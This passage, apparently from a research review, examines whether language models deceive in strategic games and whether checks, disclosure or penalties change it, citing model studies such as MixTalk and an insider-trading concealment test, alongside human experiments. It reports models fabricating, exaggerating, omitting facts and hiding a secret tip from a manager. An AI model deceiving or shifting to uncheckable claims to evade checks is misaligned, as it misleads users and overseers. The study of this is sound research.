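Taylor and Bergen also asked whether models that reason better deceive more selectively. For each model, they took the difference between its rate of false messages in Matching Pennies and its rate in a game where lying should help less, then correlated this difference with the model's score on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving. The correlation was 0.81 (p = 0.028) for the comparison with the Stag Hunt. It was not significant for the comparisons with zero payoffs or with the changed order of play.

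This correlation is weak evidence for a trade-off between reasoning and honesty. It is based on seven models, and without Claude 3 Opus it falls to about 0.62 and is no longer significant. Asking models to reason step by step raised Llama 3 70B's rate of false messages from 49% to 61% but lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's from 28% to 19%. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates may differ from those of current models.

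### Assigned promises and stated goals

Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break a promise they had assigned to it would probably also break one of its own. That doesn't follow, because a person may feel bound by a promise they chose to make but not by one somebody else assigned to them. The same group's later study, *When Agents Lie*, is better evidence because the models in it wrote their own announcements and still broke many of them.

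The other players in the promise experiment existed only as a line in the prompt, so nobody acted on the model's announcement or lost anything by trusting it. The experiment measures whether a model sticks to its announcement, but a broken promise is harmful partly because someone relied on it.

Some of the broken promises were also sensible. In one example from the fishing game, a model announces a catch of two fish and the other two players announce four each. Together they would take ten, one more than the lake can bear, and everybody would get nothing. If the model takes one fish instead, all three players keep their catch. Most people would call this a reasonable response to new information, unlike a seller's misreporting the condition of a car, but the scoring counts it as a lie.

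The prompts raise a further difficulty. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* instructed each model to maximise its outcome and repeated that goal in the rules of every game. Taylor and Bergen call the deception in their experiment spontaneous because nobody asked for it, but they also instructed the model to earn as many points for itself as possible. Neither study included a version that stated the payoffs without setting them as the goal. To keep a promise that lowered its payoff, a model would have had to disobey an explicit instruction in favour of a norm that was not in the prompt.

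The results therefore don't show that models pursue payoffs without being told to. The moral reminder halved the number of false messages with the instruction to maximise points still in place, so even these older models were responding to other things in the prompt as well as the payoff.

### Steadier play after cheap talk

Although models readily drop their announcements, two studies from 2026 found that messages between them still affect how they play. Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, had pairs of small open models play a Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. They drew a smooth curve through the average cooperation rate in each round and measured how far the actual rates were from it. Messages brought the rates significantly closer to the curve in 17 of 24 combinations of model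 and setting, and never moved them significantly further away in the main experiment.

In September, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) extended this to four games and 19,200 pairs of players in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Most of the fall came from two of the four models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. Without messages, they usually alternated between the two actions every round, and messages largely ended this. The rates for Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B fell by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

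A player can act consistently and still lie in every round. If it promises to cooperate in all ten rounds but always defects, its action never changes, so it gets a perfect stability score. Neither study reports how often actions matched messages. In the September study, the prompt told players not to disclose their actions in their messages, so many messages may have contained no promise.

Some of the steadying effect doesn't depend on the message's meaning. Lorè and colleagues replayed individual decisions with different text in place of the message. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and a few unrelated sentences, beginning "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon, the unrelated sentences lowered it about as much as the real message did. But when the same sentences appeared as a message from the partner,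 they made all four models less steady, so the models were not simply responding to extra text.

Messages also made the models more cooperative, which is harder to reconcile with the payoff view. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 42% to 72%, even though defecting pays more in any single round. But unlike in the one-round games by Shi and colleagues, the players here didn't know when the game would end, so a player maximizing its payoff could have cooperated to keep its partner cooperating.

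That explanation assumes more skill than these small models showed elsewhere. In Harmony, another of the games, the cooperative action earns a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Without messages, the models chose it in only 70% of rounds, missing the higher payoff in the other 30%. With messages, they chose it in 90%.

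## The view that checking moves deception to what cannot be checked

On the third view, a model that follows its payoffs stops making false claims that a check could catch when it faces checks, and turns to omissions and flattering claims that nobody can test. A car seller who expects the buyer to look up the accident record has a reason to report it correctly or leave it out. She has no such reason to avoid exaggerating how smoothly the car rides, because nobody can look that up.

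The strongest version of this view implies that checking leaves the receiver about as badly informed as before. If so, a drop in a model's false statements would give an auditor no evidence that the model had become more honest. In a milder version, checking only changes the mix of false claims and omissions, and the receiver may end up better informed. An experimenter has to measure what the receiver learns as well as what the sender says to distinguish the two versions.

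### A game with some checkable facts

The main evidence comes from MixTalk, Mahmud and colleagues' game with checking tools. The game has 12 or 24 facts, each with a whole-number value from 0 to 4, and tools can check half of them. In the smaller used-car game, the checkable facts include the completeness of the service record and the car's documented type of use. The uncheckable ones include its expected reliability and how gently people have driven it.

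The sender sees every value. Both players see the rules, including each other's incentives, the tools and their costs, and how the facts tend to go together. Alongside its claims, the sender writes a short statement in character as the seller. The receiver reads the message and can call tools one at a time, up to a limit that rises to eight in the larger game. It then estimates every fact, including those the sender left out.

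The sender scores highest on some facts when the receiver's estimate is right, and on others when the estimate is as high as possible. Its persuasion score is a weighted average over all the facts. Each claim, true or false, lowers the sender's total score. If a perfectly reliable tool contradicts even one claim, the persuasion score drops to zero and the deductions for claims still apply. Other tools give noisy results, which can't trigger this penalty.

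This is a heavy penalty. Suppose a truthful seller expects a persuasion score of 0.60, and inflating one fact would raise it to 0.70 if undetected. If a perfect tool checks that fact with probability p, the lie earns her 0.70 × (1 − p) on average, which beats 0.60 only when p is less than 1/7. Three checks spread at random over six facts would reach any given fact half the time, well above 1/7. A sender who wants to maximize her score should therefore fabricate only where the tool is noisy or where she can predict that the receiver won't check.

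Links between facts can also let a buyer check a claim indirectly. In a typical version of the smaller game, the score for gentle driving can't be higher than the score for documented use. A buyer who confirms a 1 for documented use then knows that a claim of 4 for gentle driving is false, although no tool tests gentle driving directly. A seller who wants to exaggerate the gentle-driving score therefore has a reason to leave out documented use.

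Mahmud and colleagues wrote five versions of each size of game, with different costs, weights and tools, and presented each version through three stories (a job application, an insurance claim and a used-car listing). Each of five models played sender with every model, including itself, as receiver. Each pairing played 90 episodes, six for each of the 15 combinations of version and story.

### What the five senders did

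As before, fabrication refers to checkable facts, exaggeration to uncheckable ones, and omission to facts left out. In cells with an arrow, the first number is for the 12-fact game and the second is for the 24-fact game.

| Sender | Fabrication, 12 facts | Exaggeration | Omission | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 0.20 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.08 → 0.50 | 0.51 → 0.54 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 → 0.40 | 0.09 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
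| GPT-5-mini | 0.04 | 0.21 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.54 | 0.51 → 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.21 | 0.17 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.52 → 0.60 | 0.47 → 0.45 |

GPT-5-mini fits the view best, since it made few false claims about checkable facts and more about uncheckable ones. Grok and Kimi also exaggerated more than they fabricated, but they had not stopped fabricating. Gemini fabricated the most in the smaller game and also left a lot out.

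GPT-4.1-mini made no false claims of either kind in either game. It omitted a lot, which could be the selective silence that the view predicts, but the view also predicts that it would exaggerate the uncheckable facts. Saving money doesn't explain its silence well. In the smaller game, it paid 0.10 in claim costs, while Kimi paid 0.12 and left out far less. Its omission score can't show whether it was hiding bad news. GPT-4.1-mini was the only one of the five models that doesn't reason at length before answering, so it may not have worked out which facts mattered.

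Kimi had the highest average payoff in the smaller game. Its fabrication score was 0.20 in both games, but Mahmud and colleagues report that receivers caught it more often in the larger one, where Grok had a higher average payoff. Grok fabricated about as much as Kimi, but receivers caught it far less often.

Part of the reason may be that a longer list gives a liar more chances to be caught. Suppose all tools are perfect and the receiver checks half of the checkable facts at random. A sender who lies about one of six facts is caught half the time, but one who lies about two of twelve is caught 77% of the time, although the proportion of lies is the same. She loses everything if even one lie is discovered. But Kimi's average payoff fell by only 0.01 between the two games, so the extra discoveries can't have hurt it much overall.

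Fabrication doesn't seem to have raised senders' earnings much. In the smaller game, GPT-5-mini earned as much as Grok with a fifth of Grok's fabrication score, and in the used-car story it earned more than any other sender. The five models differ in many other ways, but there is little sign here that a sender who gives up catchable lies loses earnings it would need to make up by other means.

All five senders omitted more in the larger game. The greater risk of discovery could explain this. The length of the list could also explain it, because a model may stop before filling in all 24 values, and the sample answer in the sender's prompt contained only four claims.

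The scores also don't show how much deception there was in total. The weights in the published definitions add up to 1, so a sender's three scores can't total more than 1 unless some distances are greater than 1. Kimi's scores in the larger game total 1.14 and Gemini's total 1.05, so at least one of the three scores must be on a different scale. The scores would need a common scale to support the claim that deception moved without shrinking.

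The sender's prompt is another reason for caution. In it, the experimenters told the model that it must communicate persuasively to maximise its payoff, described the penalty, and asked it to give plausible real-world reasons for anything it left out, framed to maintain trust. They were therefore partly asking for omissions with cover stories. In one of the smaller versions, they also made key checkable facts more expensive to state, to strengthen the incentive to omit them.

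### The same sender under three sets of rules

To test what the checks do, Mahmud and colleagues changed the rules for one pair, with Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. In the cheap-talk version, they removed the tools and set the cost of claims to zero. In the disclosure version, the receiver saw the true value of any fact the sender chose to mention.

Fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply under cheap talk. Under disclosure, Grok largely stopped fabricating but left out more, mentioning mainly the facts that favoured it. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under disclosure and least accurate under cheap talk.

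The view predicts the move to omission under disclosure, although Grok had few alternatives. A false value can't mislead a receiver who sees the true one, so Grok could hide information only by omitting it.

The comparison between cheap talk and the mixed rules fits this view less well. If checks move deception from testable claims to untestable ones, sellers should exaggerate the untestable ones more when there are checks, but Grok exaggerated less. This may be because the facts are linked, so a check on documented use also limits what a seller can claim about gentle driving.

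But the cheap-talk version removed the claim costs along with the tools, so the rise in false claims could come from the missing checks, the missing costs or both. When claims are free, a sender has less reason to leave anything out, and each additional claim is another chance to exaggerate. Removing only the tools would have separated the two effects. An even better test would make the same fact checkable in some episodes and uncheckable in others, with the same weight and cost, and count how often the sender lied about it.

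One pair of models is also weak evidence for a general claim. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) studies how models trade when they have more or less information about one another. Full information lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from trade and raised GPT-6 Luna's. The experiment shows that changing the information rules can have opposite effects on two closely related models, though it doesn't measure honesty. Grok's response may likewise be specific to Grok.

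### Two cards, one of them visible

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) reports an experiment in which 540 students at the University of Nottingham played a simpler game where only the evidence changes. The design is based on work by the theorists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein.

The sender gets two cards, each with a number from 1 to 9, and the hand is good if they add up to at least 11. He tells the receiver the value of each card and can't leave either out. She then accepts or rejects the hand. She earns a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. He earns a point whenever she accepts, so he is in the same position as the car seller.

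In the baseline, the receiver sees neither card. In a second version, she picks one card to look at before deciding, and in a third, the sender picks the card she sees. Burdea and colleagues used the same sequences of cards in all three versions, so only the evidence differs. Senders are never fined for lying, but receivers who spotted a false claim rejected the hand more than nine times in ten.

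| | No card visible | Receiver picks | Sender picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad hands reported truthfully | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| Bad hands reported as exactly 11 | 22% | 42% | 35% |
| Correct decisions by the receiver | 52% | 78% | 77% |

The small rise in truthful reports of bad hands was not statistically significant. Senders lied roughly as often as before but told different lies. When the receiver could see neither card, a sender holding an 8 and a 2 could claim anything. When the receiver was likely to see the 8, the sender's best lie was to report the 8 correctly and claim the 2 was a 3 or slightly higher.

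Most senders with a bad hand that contained a 7, 8 or 9 reported a good hand by telling the truth about the higher card and inflating only the lower one. The share who did this was 79% when the sender chose the visible card and 61% when the receiver did. Senders who chose the card showed the higher one 96% of the time and almost never misreported it. When the receiver chose, she found a false claim in 30% of the hands that senders had reported as good.

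So people do move their lies to the card less likely to be seen. But even though lies were nearly as common, the receivers' decisions became much more accurate because they learned a lot about the hand from the visible card. Burdea and colleagues repeated the experiment with a lower threshold of 9 and found the same pattern, with correct decisions rising from 64% to 87% and 83%. These results favour the milder version of the view and count against the claim that checks leave the receiver no better off.

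Theory also predicts that some of the remaining lies succeed. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, she accepts only if the sender reports a good hand and shows her a card of 7 or more. Of the 81 possible hands, 12 are bad but contain such a card, and senders who hold them lie successfully about their other card. Another 3 are good but contain no such card, and she rejects them. She is right in 66 of the 81 cases, or 81%, only slightly better than the students managed.

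### Silence when nobody can lie

The Nottingham senders had to make a claim about both cards, so their experiment can't show whether checks also lead to omissions. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the opposite case, where senders could withhold what they knew but couldn't lie about it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, so unravelling was incomplete.

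Withholding worked because many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5 and a buyer who hears nothing guesses 2.5. Sellers of 1s and 2s do better by keeping quiet, and if they are equally common, the buyer overestimates quality by 1 on average. Jin and colleagues asked participants what they expected the other side to do. Senders' expectations were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. This suggests that people stay silent because they expect to benefit, rather than because they overlook the option of disclosing.

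If so, how much senders switch from lying to omission depends on the receiver as much as on the check. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not suspicious enough of silence when they got no repeated feedback. A buyer who learns what silent sellers were hiding, even after he has paid, can be more sceptical the next time a seller stays silent.

Checkable information can also make people say more than theory predicts. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, varied whether messages were verifiable and how far senders could commit in advance to a rule for what they would say. In theory, commitment should increase the information that gets through when messages can't be verified, because it makes them credible. It should reduce that information when messages are verifiable, because a sender who has committed to keeping quiet about bad news can resist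 the pressure to reveal it.

Participants mostly responded in these directions, but some senders failed to take account of their ability to commit. They revealed too much when their messages were verifiable and too little when they weren't, so verifiability helped their receivers more than the theory predicted. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a sender always recovers by omission what she loses by having to tell the truth. Model senders may not make this mistake, and MixTalk gave them no way to commit.

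### Misleading statements without any check

Plain lies were rare in a bargaining experiment that had no checks. They should have been common there if checks push models from plain lies to subtler kinds of deception. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had pairs of models haggle over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. The seller had a private minimum price and the buyer a private maximum. In some games, one side also knew the other's limit. The two exchanged offers and free-form messages for up to six rounds.

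GPT-5.2 then judged how honest the better-informed side had been about its own limit. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being fully helpful even against its own interest. The average scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B all fell between 1.01 and 1.26. Scores of 0 were rare, so most conversations must have scored at or near 1, "misleading but technically true".

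In one example, a seller who could have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price. That is misleading about the seller's limit but doesn't misstate it, and a buyer used to haggling might not expect more candor. The judge was also one of the five players, although its own scores were close to the others'.

These models already avoided outright lies when nobody could catch them, so a similar preference in MixTalk, where their claims might be checked, need not be a response to checking. It may come from training that discourages false statements more than misleading ones. The preference may also be fragile, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that further training for financial profit made the models better bargainers and less honest.

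A model that turns to omission must also be able to withhold information. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) tested this with a party game in which all players but one know a secret and must find the outsider without revealing it. Models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 could identify the outsider but gave the secret away, and they won far less often than even trivial strategies would have. Players must give hints that their teammates understand and the outsider doesn't. Leaving one line out of a used-car listing is much easier, so models that play this game badly may still omit facts selectively in MixTalk.

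*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models respond to what a receiver can find out. A model called Alpha trades shares on a secret tip about a merger and later has to say whether it had received non-public information before the trade. The experimenters varied only whether Amy, the manager reading the report, already knew about the tip. If she knows, a false denial can't mislead her, much as a lie fails when the receiver has already run a perfect check.

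Amy's knowledge changed the models' preference for concealment, even with no money at stake. The effect was 59 percentage points for a Gemma model and 25 for a Qwen model when the questions were framed positively, but only 8 points and 1 point when they were framed negatively. Unlike the MixTalk comparison, this experiment holds the rest of the situation fixed. But the models could only admit or deny one fact, so the experiment can't show whether a model that stops denying it would deceive in another way instead.

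## Whether the prospect of a later check is enough without a penalty

A car seller who cares only about the sale has no reason to admit a fault if a later check carries no penalty. A seller who also doesn't want to be thought a liar, even by a stranger, might still admit it.

The three views make different predictions about claims that a later check can test and claims that it can't:

| View | Kind of claim | No check | Later check, no penalty | Later check with a penalty |
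|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tell the truth | Checkable | True | True | True |
| | Uncheckable | True | True | True |
| Models follow their payoffs | Checkable | False when a lie pays | Same as with no check | True once the expected penalty exceeds the gain |
| | Uncheckable | False when a lie pays | Same as with no check | Same as with no check |
| Checking moves deception | Checkable | False when a lie pays | No change, unless the sender avoids exposure for its own sake | Fewer false claims, more omissions |
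| | Uncheckable | False when a lie pays | No change, unless the sender avoids exposure for its own sake | More exaggeration |

On both of the last two views, a large enough penalty stops the seller from making false claims about the accident record. The views differ on how much she exaggerates the smoothness of the ride. On the payoff view, she exaggerates it as much as before, because doing so still benefits her just as much. On the third view, she exaggerates it more to make up for what she can no longer say about accidents.

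Abeler and colleagues found that people lie less when a researcher can see the truth, which none of the views predicts. Other experimenters have tested whether people also lie less when the person they are advising will find out the truth.

### When people know the receiver will find out

Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2014), in *The role of ex post transparency in information transmission*, studied senders who knew the payoffs of three options and receivers who didn't. The sender told the receiver which option would earn the receiver the most, and the receiver accepted or rejected the advice. If the receiver accepted honest advice, the sender earned €5. The most profitable lie changed the payoffs as follows:

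| Case | Sender's gain from the lie | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1 | €1 |
| 2 | €1 | €10 |
| 3 | €10 | €10 |

In one version, the receiver learned only her own payoff. In the others, she was also certain to see, or had a 50% chance of seeing, what every option would have paid. Both players knew the probability beforehand, and the receiver could do nothing about a lie she discovered.

The 50% chance of disclosure significantly reduced deception in the second case, where a small gain for the sender cost the receiver a lot. Behnk and colleagues found no significant reduction elsewhere. These results don't establish that a 50% chance of disclosure deters deception better than certain disclosure, which would be strange. The same researchers reported in *Punishment and disclosure probabilities in an experimental deception game* (2017) that senders' messages did not differ significantly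 between the two probabilities.

The study also tested three cases at two probabilities, which gave it six chances to find an effect. If disclosure did nothing, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time. These tests weren't independent, because each sender faced all three cases, so the actual figure may differ, but one positive result out of six is still modest evidence.

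Less deception does not necessarily mean more honesty. *Reducing deception through subsequent transparency* (2012), an earlier version of the study, attributes the fall in deception partly to embarrassment, but reports that disclosure raised honesty only under particular conditions. Disclosure also strongly increased the use of another false message, which recommended the option that paid both players €3.

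Most senders who chose this message in the two disclosure versions expected the receiver to reject it. After a rejection, the computer picked one of the other two options at random, and both paid the sender more than €3. So these senders were trying to profit from the receiver's distrust, even though their message looks like a clumsy attempt at fairness. A researcher who counted only the most profitable lie would miss them.

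Knowing that the receiver would find out was not enough to make most senders honest. When disclosure was certain, 31% of senders were honest in the first case, 38% in the second and 14% in the third.

Poulsen and Zevallos-Porles (2019), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Endogenous Ex-Post Information Acquisition*, found much less lying in a similar game, but disclosure again made little difference. Honest advice earned each player £10, while a successful lie earned the sender £14 and left the receiver with £6. 26% of senders lied when the receiver never learned the truth, compared with 23% when she always learned it.

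With disclosure, the receiver could also write to the sender afterwards, so a liar risked a rebuke as well as exposure. One receiver wrote "lol, liar liar pants on fire". Only 10% of receivers expected the sender to lie when disclosure was certain, compared with 28% when there was none.

With about 40 senders in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The difference of about 3 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 19 points. Poulsen and Zevallos-Porles also describe a 2015 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues in which senders did lie less when they knew the receiver would learn the truth. So the human evidence is mixed, and any effect of disclosure alone seems to depend on the game.

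In two further versions, the receiver could choose whether to find out. When the information was free, 93% of receivers looked, and when it cost £1, 23% did. Among senders who expected the receiver to look, 14 of 58 lied, compared with 9 of 22 among those who didn't. The difference is consistent with people disliking exposure, but it wasn't statistically significant. The senders also formed these expectations themselves, so more honest people may have been more likely to expect a check.

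*On Lies and Hard Truths* (Behnk and Reuben, 2021) suggests that a later check could fail to prevent lying or even make it more likely. The experiment compared lying with openly promoting an outcome that the sender knew was unfair to the receiver. Senders preferred to lie when they had social contact with the receiver and she could judge whether they had treated her unfairly. A lie can postpone the awkward moment until the receiver sees her earnings, so a sender who cares about embarrassment may still lie when exposure comes later.

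*Sharing Guilt* reports that advisers behaved less considerately when customers could inform themselves more cheaply before acting. It proposes that advisers feel less guilty when the customer could have avoided the loss. This explanation applies less well to a later check, because by then the customer can no longer protect herself.

### Adding a penalty

In *Punishing liars* (2018), Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego added a penalty to their game. A receiver who had accepted false advice and then learned the truth could reduce the sender's payoff to €2 at no cost to herself. In the comparison group, receivers were also certain to learn the truth but could not penalize the sender, so any difference between the groups comes from the penalty rather than disclosure.

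The researchers then lowered the probability of disclosure but kept the penalty. The table shows the share of senders who were honest, calculated for the lower probabilities from the paper's regression coefficients. It also shows the average payoff from the most profitable lie, assuming the receiver accepts the advice and punishes every lie she discovers. Honest advice always pays €5 if she accepts it.

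| Chance of disclosure | Penalty | Payoff from lying, cases 1 and 2 | Honest, case 1 | Honest, case 2 | Payoff from lying, case 3 | Honest, case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | €6.00 | 31% | 38% | €15.00 | 14% |
| 100% | Yes | €2.00 | 87% | 80% | €2.00 | 70% |
| 50% | Yes | €4.00 | 88% | 78% | €8.50 | 66% |
| 25% | Yes | €5.00 | 57% | 40% | €11.75 | 23% |
| 10% | Yes | €5.60 | 77% | 67% | €13.70 | 27% |

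The first two rows are the most direct test of the penalty, since disclosure is certain in both. The penalty raised honesty by 42 to 56 percentage points. It also raised the share of receivers who accepted the advice from 33% to 70%.

In the first two cases, most senders were honest even when the chance of disclosure was only 10%, although a sender who expected the receiver to accept his advice would gain by lying. Behnk and colleagues suggest that people dread the punishment itself, beyond the money they lose, and may give too much weight to small chances.

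In the third case, some of the honesty at a 50% chance of disclosure may have been strategic. A sender whose honest advice was rejected there earned €9 on average from the computer's random choice, compared with €4 after a rejected lie. Honesty therefore paid better for a sender who put the chance of acceptance below about 59%. When Behnk and colleagues asked senders for this estimate, the average was 54%.

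The low rates of honesty at a 25% chance of a check are hard to explain. Based on the payoffs, senders should have been more honest than at 10%, but they were less honest in all three cases. Each group had only 30 senders, and the number who were honest fell by six, eight and one, so chance could account for part of the pattern. The experiment provides better evidence that a penalty matters than of exactly how often checks have to happen.

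It also gives little evidence about how large a penalty has to be, since a punished sender always ended up with €2. Behnk and colleagues review earlier experiments with other penalties. In three of them, the receiver had to give up all her own earnings to punish the sender, and the possibility of punishment did not reduce lying overall. In another, punishing was fairly cheap for the receiver but cost the sender only about a quarter of his endowment. There, the possibility of punishment reduced the bias in the sender's advice only if the receiver knew about the conflict of interest beforehand.

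In a further experiment, senders did lie less when a third party could halve their payoff at no cost to the third party. The effect disappeared when the third party profited from punishing or when receivers didn't know that punishment was possible. These games differed in many ways besides the size of the penalty, but the results suggest that senders also consider whether anyone will impose it.

### Threats and promises in the sustainability game

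Bhandary and colleagues tested language models in a sustainability game, published in June 2026. Twenty copies of GPT-5-mini build up industry and armies, and if they exhaust a shared biosphere, the game ends and everyone loses. Each player has about five neighbours and can attack one of them per turn to seize some of its industry. In runs with announcements, players can also tell their neighbours whom they will attack next.

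The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with the player's next action and sorted them into five kinds:

| Announcement | Next action | Name | Counted as a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | No attack | Honest peace | No |
| Attack player 1 | Attacks player 1 | Honest threat | No |
| Attack player 1 | No attack | Bluff | Yes |
| Attack player 1 | Attacks player 2 | Diversion | Yes |
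| No attack | Attacks player 1 | Backstab | Yes |

When the prompt gave no permission to lie, 44% of the announcements counted as lies, compared with 65% when it gave explicit permission. Diversions accounted for most of the increase, rising from 17% to 34% of announcements. Backstabs made up about 0.4% to 2% in every condition.

Each kind of lie is a broken announcement, and a model may break an announcement because it changed its plan, so the 44% rate could overstate deliberate deception. Lying increased when models were told they could lie, which is better evidence that some of it was deliberate, because the permission changed neither the rules nor the value of attacking anybody. But a model told that it may lie could also take this as a hint that it should.

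The low rate of backstabs should also be interpreted carefully, because it is a share of all announcements, not just promises of peace. If players rarely promised peace, backstabs would be rare even if players often broke those promises.

Memory of neighbours' past reliability had little effect on the overall lie rate, although backstabs became even rarer. By contrast, permission to lie had raised the rate by 21 percentage points.

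Players had some reason to know that others could compare what they announced with what they did. In every run with announcements, the prompt showed each player its own last announcement and those of its neighbours. In runs with memory, a player reading its neighbours' records could infer that the neighbours were reading its record too. But Bhandary and colleagues describe the record as a way to judge other players' announcements, so the unchanged lie rate doesn't show that players thought about their own records and decided to lie anyway.

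The record isn't a pure case of a check without a penalty either, because neighbours could stop believing a player with a bad record, or attack that player. The result is some evidence against the view that a visible record makes models truthful by itself. But it fits the payoff view only if a player gained little from being believed, which can't be determined from the lie rate. The record did seem to matter to the players who read it, because the share of runs in which the biosphere collapsed fell from 13% to zero.

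### Whether a model believes what the prompt says about security

An experimenter studying later checks has to tell the sender that one is coming, and the sender may not believe it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (March 2026), Bottazzi and Park studied a related problem of trust by asking ten models to act for an inventor negotiating with an investor. The inventor needs to describe the invention to sell it, but the investor could then use the idea without paying.

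A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents outsiders can't read, could solve this. If the negotiation fails, the program deletes everything the inventor's agent revealed. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a proof that the right program is running. In the experiment, the environment and the proof were both simulated. The researchers varied what each model read about them, and another model scored how much of the invention it disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything:

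| | Statement that the environment is not secure | Statement that it is secure | Same statement, proof succeeds | Same statement, proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

On average, a successful proof added almost nothing to the effect of a statement alone, but the models differed widely. Of the ten, seven disclosed more after the proof and three disclosed less. GPT-5.2 responded mainly to the statement, and the proof raised its disclosure by only 4%. Grok 3 hardly responded to the statement but disclosed more after the proof. A failed proof made all ten models more guarded than the statement alone had.

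The study measures willingness to disclose rather than truthfulness. A model that keeps the invention secret scores 0 without saying anything false. The proof is also about what happens to the model's information, not whether anyone will check its claims. So the results can't show whether a later check makes a sender more honest.

It is difficult to test whether the prospect of a later check is enough without a penalty. If a prompt announces a check and a model's messages don't change, the prospect of exposure may have no effect on the model, or the model may treat the check as unlikely to happen. Experimenters could address this problem by including checks in practice rounds before measuring the model's answers. An average over several models could also hide opposite responses, which experimenters could address by reporting each model separately.

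The model experiments by Mahmud and colleagues, Taylor and Bergen, and Bhandary and colleagues don't isolate the effect of a later check. A cleaner experiment would give a model the same private fact and the same payoffs in every round, and change only the stated chance that the receiver learns the truth after acting. The receiver would have no way to respond and would never meet the model again. The check could never reveal half of the facts, so researchers could see whether the model shifted its false claims to those. A second series would keep the chance of a check fixed and change only the penalty. Researchers can ask a model thousands of times, whereas Behnk and colleagues had about 30 senders for each probability.

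## Whether reviews, reputation and verifiable service keep model sellers honest

In most markets, a buyer who discovers after paying that a seller's claim was false takes his business elsewhere or leaves a bad review, but nobody fines the seller. In theory, this deters a seller from lying only if he expects to lose more in future sales than he gains from the lie. Several simulated markets from 2026 use language models as sellers. They differ in how much buyers can find out and in how much the seller loses when they do.

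### When the buyer can't tell what he needed

A driver takes his car to a garage because it's making a knocking noise. The mechanic replaces the gearbox for $3,000 and the noise stops, but the driver still doesn't know whether a $50 part would have fixed it. Economists call a service like this a credence good, because even after the purchase the buyer has to trust the seller about what he needed. Medical treatment and legal advice are other examples.

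An expert who knows more than the customer can cheat in three ways:

| Fraud | What the expert does | What the customer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Under-treatment | Gives a small treatment for a big problem | The problem is still there |
| Over-treatment | Gives a big treatment for a small problem | Nothing, because the problem is gone |
| Overcharging | Gives the small treatment and bills for the big one | Nothing, if the problem is gone and he can't verify the treatment |

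Customers can detect only under-treatment without help. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, March 2026) uses GPT-5.1 to play both sides of such a market. Four experts post a price for each treatment, and four customers each choose an expert or stay away. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem. Solving it is worth $10 to the customer, and staying away is worth $1.60. The big treatment costs the expert $6 and solves either problem, while the small one costs $2 and solves only small problems. The experts send no messages, so their claims are implicit in what they bill for.

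With no rules, an expert who cares only about profit gives every customer the small treatment and bills for the big one. Customers who expect this know the treatment will work half the time, so they will pay at most $3.40. Prices are whole dollars, and competition brings the price of the big treatment down to $3. The eight players together then earn $12 a round, half of the $24 that honest treatment would produce.

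Verifiability means the customer can see which treatment he got, so the expert has to charge the price for that treatment. This rules out overcharging, and in theory it also stops over-treatment and under-treatment. If the expert charges $3 for the small treatment and $7 for the big one, and makes $1 on either, he has no reason to choose the wrong one. Customers who understand this go only to experts with equal profit margins. Under liability, the expert has to solve the problem, which rules out under-treatment directly.

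In single-round markets, the theory's predictions held only when experts were liable. Under liability, every customer visited an expert, and experts with selfish goals or no goals overcharged when they could. This moved money from customers to experts without reducing the total. With no rules, those same experts always planned to under-treat and overcharge, and customers stayed away from them.

Under verifiability, the experts told to maximise their own payoff posted equal margins on both treatments, at average prices of $5 and $9, but attracted no customers. Customers instead chose experts with no stated goal, whose prices of $4 and $7 made the small treatment more profitable. Customers therefore seem to have looked at the price level and ignored the margins. The experts with equal margins often planned to cheat anyway, so their prices would have been a poor guide to honesty.

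### Sixteen rounds with the same experts

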